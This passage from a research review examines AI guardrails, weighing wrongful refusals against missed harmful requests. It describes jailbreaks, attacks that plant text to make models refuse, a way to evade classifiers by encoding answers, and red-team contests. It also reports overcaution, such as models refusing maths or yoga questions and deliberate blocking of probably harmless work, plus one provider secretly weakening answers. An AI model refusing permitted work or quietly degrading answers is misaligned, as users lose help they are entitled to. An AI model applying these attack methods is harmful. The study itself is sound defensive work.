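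Models used as judges can also refuse. When Lee and colleagues compared models as judges of harmful replies, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, but it assessed only 77.4% of the material and refused the rest. They chose a panel of three other models that judged everything. This problem is likely to be more common in tests of induced refusals, because the judge may read the same planted text as the system under test. AgentDojo avoids it by using ordinary code to check, for example, whether the agent paid the right bill.

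### Test prompts and real traffic

Benchmark designers have to guess what a guardrail will wrongly block. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked in Unit 42's test, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. A test made of dangerous-sounding sentences would have missed nearly all of these. XSTest also uses only single English sentences, and the results in Korean suggest that over-refusal in English is a poor guide to over-refusal in other languages.

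Most of these tests are also too small to measure low error rates. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary requests, a random sample of 250 has a 29% chance of containing no wrongful blocks. XSTest and OR-Bench avoid this problem by choosing prompts that are likely to cause refusals, but their results don't show how often ordinary users get refused.

Developers can find false refusals by sampling blocked requests from their own traffic. In the example of a million requests, only 95 of the roughly 5,100 blocked requests are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 200 of them at random will find about 196 false refusals. Sampling is impractical for finding missed harmful requests, because only five are among the nearly 995,000 requests that got through, and a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 to find one. To find those errors, developers still have to write harmful requests themselves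 and see which ones get past the guardrail.

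## What training against one failure does to the other

A developer who finds too many false refusals can raise the threshold, but this only moves the guardrail along the same ROC curve, so more harmful requests get through. Making the guardrail better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones raises the curve and can reduce both errors at once.

Suppose a guardrail's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful requests follow the same curve with a higher average, $d$. If the guardrail blocks requests that score above a threshold $t$, it blocks a share $1-\Phi(t)$ of the harmless requests and misses a share $\Phi(t-d)$ of the harmful ones, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the standard bell curve below $x$. The last column of the table adds an attack in which planted text raises the score of every harmless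 request by 3.

| Guardrail | $d$ | $t$ | Harmless blocked | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 84% |
| Stricter threshold | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93% |
| Better discrimination | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Better discrimination, looser threshold | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 69% |

The stricter threshold makes the attack more successful. Better discrimination alone doesn't affect the attack, because the planted text still adds 3 points. To make the attack less successful, the developer has to use the improvement to loosen the threshold, or train the guardrail to give planted text less weight.

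### A direction that produces refusals

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found that whether a model refuses depends largely on how far its activations point in one direction.

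To find the direction, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They averaged the activations just after the end of the instruction and took the difference:

$$r = \text{average for harmful instructions} - \text{average for harmless instructions}$$

They calculated this difference at many points in the model and kept the one that worked best on other instructions. Then they added $r$ to the activations at a single layer while each model read 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answered such instructions now refused them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't help because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers' edit had caused the refusal, so the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the actual reason.

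An attacker who can only plant text can't edit activations directly, but the text may push them in the same direction. That would help explain why gibberish and a fake system message can both cause a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that some jailbreak strings weaken the refusal signal, but they didn't test strings meant to strengthen it. The models they studied are also more than two years old, and a separate guardrail may work differently.

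### Harmless prompts that resemble malicious ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked for the cause of ordinary false refusals in three open models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The classifiers did this accurately, but they also classified most of 100 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench as malicious.

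The test may exaggerate the overlap. The classifiers had seen no harmless prompts about dangerous subjects during training, so they may have learned to recognize the subject rather than the harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, got a better result by recording which harmless prompts each prompt most resembled at every layer. On Llama 2, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. It also flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, which is far too many for a public service. Still, the models evidently contain information that could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts with alarming words.

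If alarming but harmless prompts lie close to malicious ones, training a model to refuse the malicious ones will tend to affect both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore give less weight to malicious training examples that closely resemble falsely refused prompts. The weight of example $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\cos(x_i, h)}{T}\right)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the example's activations, $h$ is the average for falsely refused prompts, and $T$ controls how much the weights differ. The cosine is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The researchers also put the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model has more context before it refuses.

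The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts that the models refused. RB is an existing defence that the team used for comparison.

| Model | Jailbreaks: original | With repair | With RB | False refusals: original | With repair | With RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 81.1 |
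| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 64.9 |

Only Llama clearly improved on both counts. Its false refusals fell from 65.2% to 39.0% on OR-Bench and from 44.4% to 24.8% on FalseReject, but rose by one point on a third test. The FalseReject drop is more convincing because the researchers had used OR-Bench prompts to calculate $h$. Mistral became much better protected, but its false refusals rose by more than half. Qwen hardly changed.

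*TERM* (November 2026) reports a defence that blocked more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless prompts than seven other defences on all three models in its main comparison. Neither this comparison nor the repair's tests included text planted to cause refusals.

### Whether refusal training creates new triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful requests from a safety-training dataset and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally.

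They then trained a version of Llama 3 that refuses very little. It refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Mixing in ordinary harmless examples, weighted four times as heavily as the refusals, lowered the rate only to 71%. When the researchers reworded the remainders until they had little in common with the originals, the model still refused 45%.

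Another version of the training protects against jailbreaks that begin the model's answer with a few cooperative words, by teaching the model to refuse even after such an opening. This training, which again included ordinary examples, raised Llama 2's refusal rate on the harmless remainders from 22% to 67%.

A model can learn to treat the harmless parts of a dangerous request as reasons to refuse. An attacker might then cause refusals with everyday phrases, which a filter for alarming words would miss. Xue and colleagues tested whether the models refused harmless requests by accident, but not whether planted text could make them refuse other requests.

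To fix this, they use the remainders as harmless training examples. The table shows the effect on the Llama 3 model, in percent.

| Test | Before training | Refusals plus about 22,000 ordinary examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
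| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A small set of closely matched examples worked much better than a large general one, though the model also answered slightly more harmful requests. When the team made the examples less similar to the harmful requests, the model answered fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones, so some of the trade-off remained.

No commercial model refuses 96% of maths questions, so this training was much cruder than what large developers do. The team also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. The experiment shows that refusal training can create new triggers, but it doesn't measure how many a carefully trained model has.

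Nobody seems to have tested whether jailbreak training makes refusal-inducing attacks more successful. A direct test would run the same attack on one model before and after the training. The attacks succeed more often on newer versions of Llama Guard, which is consistent with this effect, but those versions differ in other ways too.

### Whether learning to ignore alarming text weakens real refusals

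The opposite worry is that a model trained to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous will also help people who mean harm. *FalseReject* (2025), which supplies training data as well as the benchmark, tested this by training several models on its prompts and then attacking them with well-known jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded about as often as before the training, or less often. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, became more resistant to every attack.

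This is encouraging, but Xue and colleagues found that their matched examples slightly raised the share of harmful requests that got an answer. The difference may come from the training data or from the baseline, since Xue and colleagues compared their model with one that refused almost everything. In both cases the harmless examples were requests from a user, so a model that learns from them to answer a question about a bomb-shaped cake may not learn to ignore a paragraph about bombs in a web page.

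Another method comes closer to that skill. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to respond in the same way with or without irrelevant text around a request:

1. The model answers a plain request, and the researchers save the answer, $y$.
2. They wrap the same request in extra text, such as a jailbreak.
3. They train the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped request, by minimizing

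$$-\log p(y \mid \text{wrapped request})$$

For jailbreaks, the plain request is harmful and the saved answer is normally a refusal, so the model learns to keep refusing. The method made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's activations instead of its answers, but this worked less well against jailbreaks.

A developer could use the same procedure against induced refusals by starting with a harmless request, saving the helpful answer, and adding weapons text as the wrapper. Irpan and colleagues didn't test this. The training could backfire if the model learned to always ignore weapons text. The training data would need matching cases in which the user asks for the dangerous material, so that the model learned to react to what the user wants and not merely to the words in the prompt.

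### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

The best long-run evidence from deployed guardrails concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with written rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow school chemistry and forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples for each rule, and the researchers translate them, reword them and put them in the form of jailbreaks. They then train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the guarded model writes them.

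The prototype was designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people attacked it for more than 3,000 hours in total, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a jailbreak that got useful answers to all ten target questions. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable.

An improved version with similar coverage had a false positive rate of about 1.7%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused traffic at a rate 0.38 percentage points higher than the same model without classifiers and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

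Sharma and colleagues described more kinds of harmless content in the rules, varied the training data and reset the thresholds. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits on ordinary conversations and OR-Bench. A looser threshold can't explain the whole improvement, because the version with similar coverage also stopped more of the attacks recorded during the contest. But people had designed those attacks to beat the prototype, which gave the newer system an advantage.

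In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then addressed a weakness of checking questions and answers separately. An attacker could have the model write its answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, and then reduced the compute it needed. The table compares four systems, with the compute used by the previous generation's guardrail set to 100.

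| System | Computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production version begins with a probe, a simple calculation on activations the main model has already produced. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block an exchange. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to get past it.

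Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, but a single flaw is too little evidence to prove it. The system in the row above, at its measured flaw rate, would also show one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate, which is firmer evidence of progress. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own run. The 2025 figure came from different rules and traffic, so the real fall is probably closer to a third. The cost savings are much larger and clearer.

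The false refusal rate can be low on average but high in some fields. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the newer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to cause a block. This might weaken the effect of a very short planted string but would do little against a whole paragraph about weapons. In both papers, the red-teamers only tried to get harmful answers out.

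### Fable 5's safety margin

The classifiers for Claude Fable 5 cover much more, including cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said these classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, and it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic above because a session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would contain at least one block.

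The safeguards affected some users much more than others. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these the "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only harmless material. But the same strictness makes planted text more effective at triggering blocks.

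Two events that summer added to the false refusals. When Anthropic stopped secretly weakening some answers about AI development, it said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. Then Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the extra refusals probably added little direct protection.

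After restoring access in July, Anthropic published a more detailed framework for cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
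| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart | Allow |

The last category includes the work that Hugging Face couldn't do in July. The framework sorts requests by activity, but a classifier has to infer the activity from text, and a log from a break-in is full of commands that belong in the first two categories. The classifier can therefore misjudge a request even when the rule is clear. The same page proposes a five-level scale for jailbreak severity, based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do and how easily others could find and use it. The page has no equivalent scale for text that makes the model refuse.

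Anthropic achieved August's 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks by rewriting the rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asking experts for comments and retraining the classifier. It says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for those the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from telling harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately and how much from applying a looser standard.

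A developer can also reduce false refusals by making the model less dangerous. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, and that the model's cybersecurity safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's. If a model is less useful to attackers, a harmful request that gets past the guardrail does less damage, so the developer can set a looser threshold.

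### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has changed what it trains its models to avoid. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the older training failed. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

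Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer. If $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1, the model's reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A complete but dangerous answer has a safety score of $s=0$, so it earns no reward. A bare refusal is safe but has low helpfulness, so it earns little. If a general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it earns 0.6. The model can also earn a reward by explaining why it refuses and suggesting a safe alternative.

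Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the other's. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also beat o3 on both measures, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The remaining mistakes became less serious. On a set of biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But in the controlled comparison, unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly more common. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

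In principle, judging the answer should help against planted text. A summary of a web page is harmless even if the page contains a paragraph about nuclear weapons, and a correct analysis of a fingerprinting script doesn't help anyone make a poison. But the invented warnings in TabooRAG stopped GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, from answering most questions. Those warnings make the answer itself seem irresponsible, so a model that weighs the consequences of its answer may still refuse. Astra's refusal to untangle the fingerprinting script is another sign that OpenAI hasn't solved the problem, although a separate guardrail could have contributed.

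### Remedies outside training

The software around a model can usually identify whether text came from the user, a file or a website, and it could label the text accordingly for the guardrail. The guardrail could then allow an alarming paragraph in a file if neither the user's request nor the model's answer related to it. The labels would have to come from the software, because an attacker could fake any label written in the text itself.

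This wouldn't solve every case, because someone who wants help with a weapon could put the request in a file. A guardrail that reads the whole exchange, like Anthropic's newer classifiers, might still catch the harmful answer even if it had ignored the file. The evidence so far is mixed and comes from models rather than guardrails. SecAlign protected models well against tuned blocker documents, but StruQ didn't.

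A scanner that won't explain a piece of malware could still give a partial answer, reporting that the file contains text about weapons and that it hasn't checked the rest. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model towards explanations and safe alternatives without changing how often it refuses. That would help a user who can act on the explanation, but an automated pipeline might do worse with a polite partial answer than with a blunt refusal, because the software could treat the partial answer as a finished job.

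**Appealing to a person.** Users of Fable 5 can report a mistaken block with a thumbs-down or a feedback command, and developers who call the model from their own programs can file an appeal form, according to a company statement reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic says it uses the reports to adjust its classifiers. This process is probably too slow to help someone in the middle of a cyberattack.

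Appeals could still help uncover attacks. A single user can't tell a planted trigger from ordinary over-caution, but a developer who received many complaints about the same web page or software package would have good reason to inspect it. This works only if people know that a block occurred and the reviewer can see the files involved, which some companies won't allow.

A provider can remove safeguards for vetted users in some subjects but not others. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned a programme that would give selected researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. This limits what a dishonest member could do, though planted text about a subject that is still safeguarded could cause a refusal.
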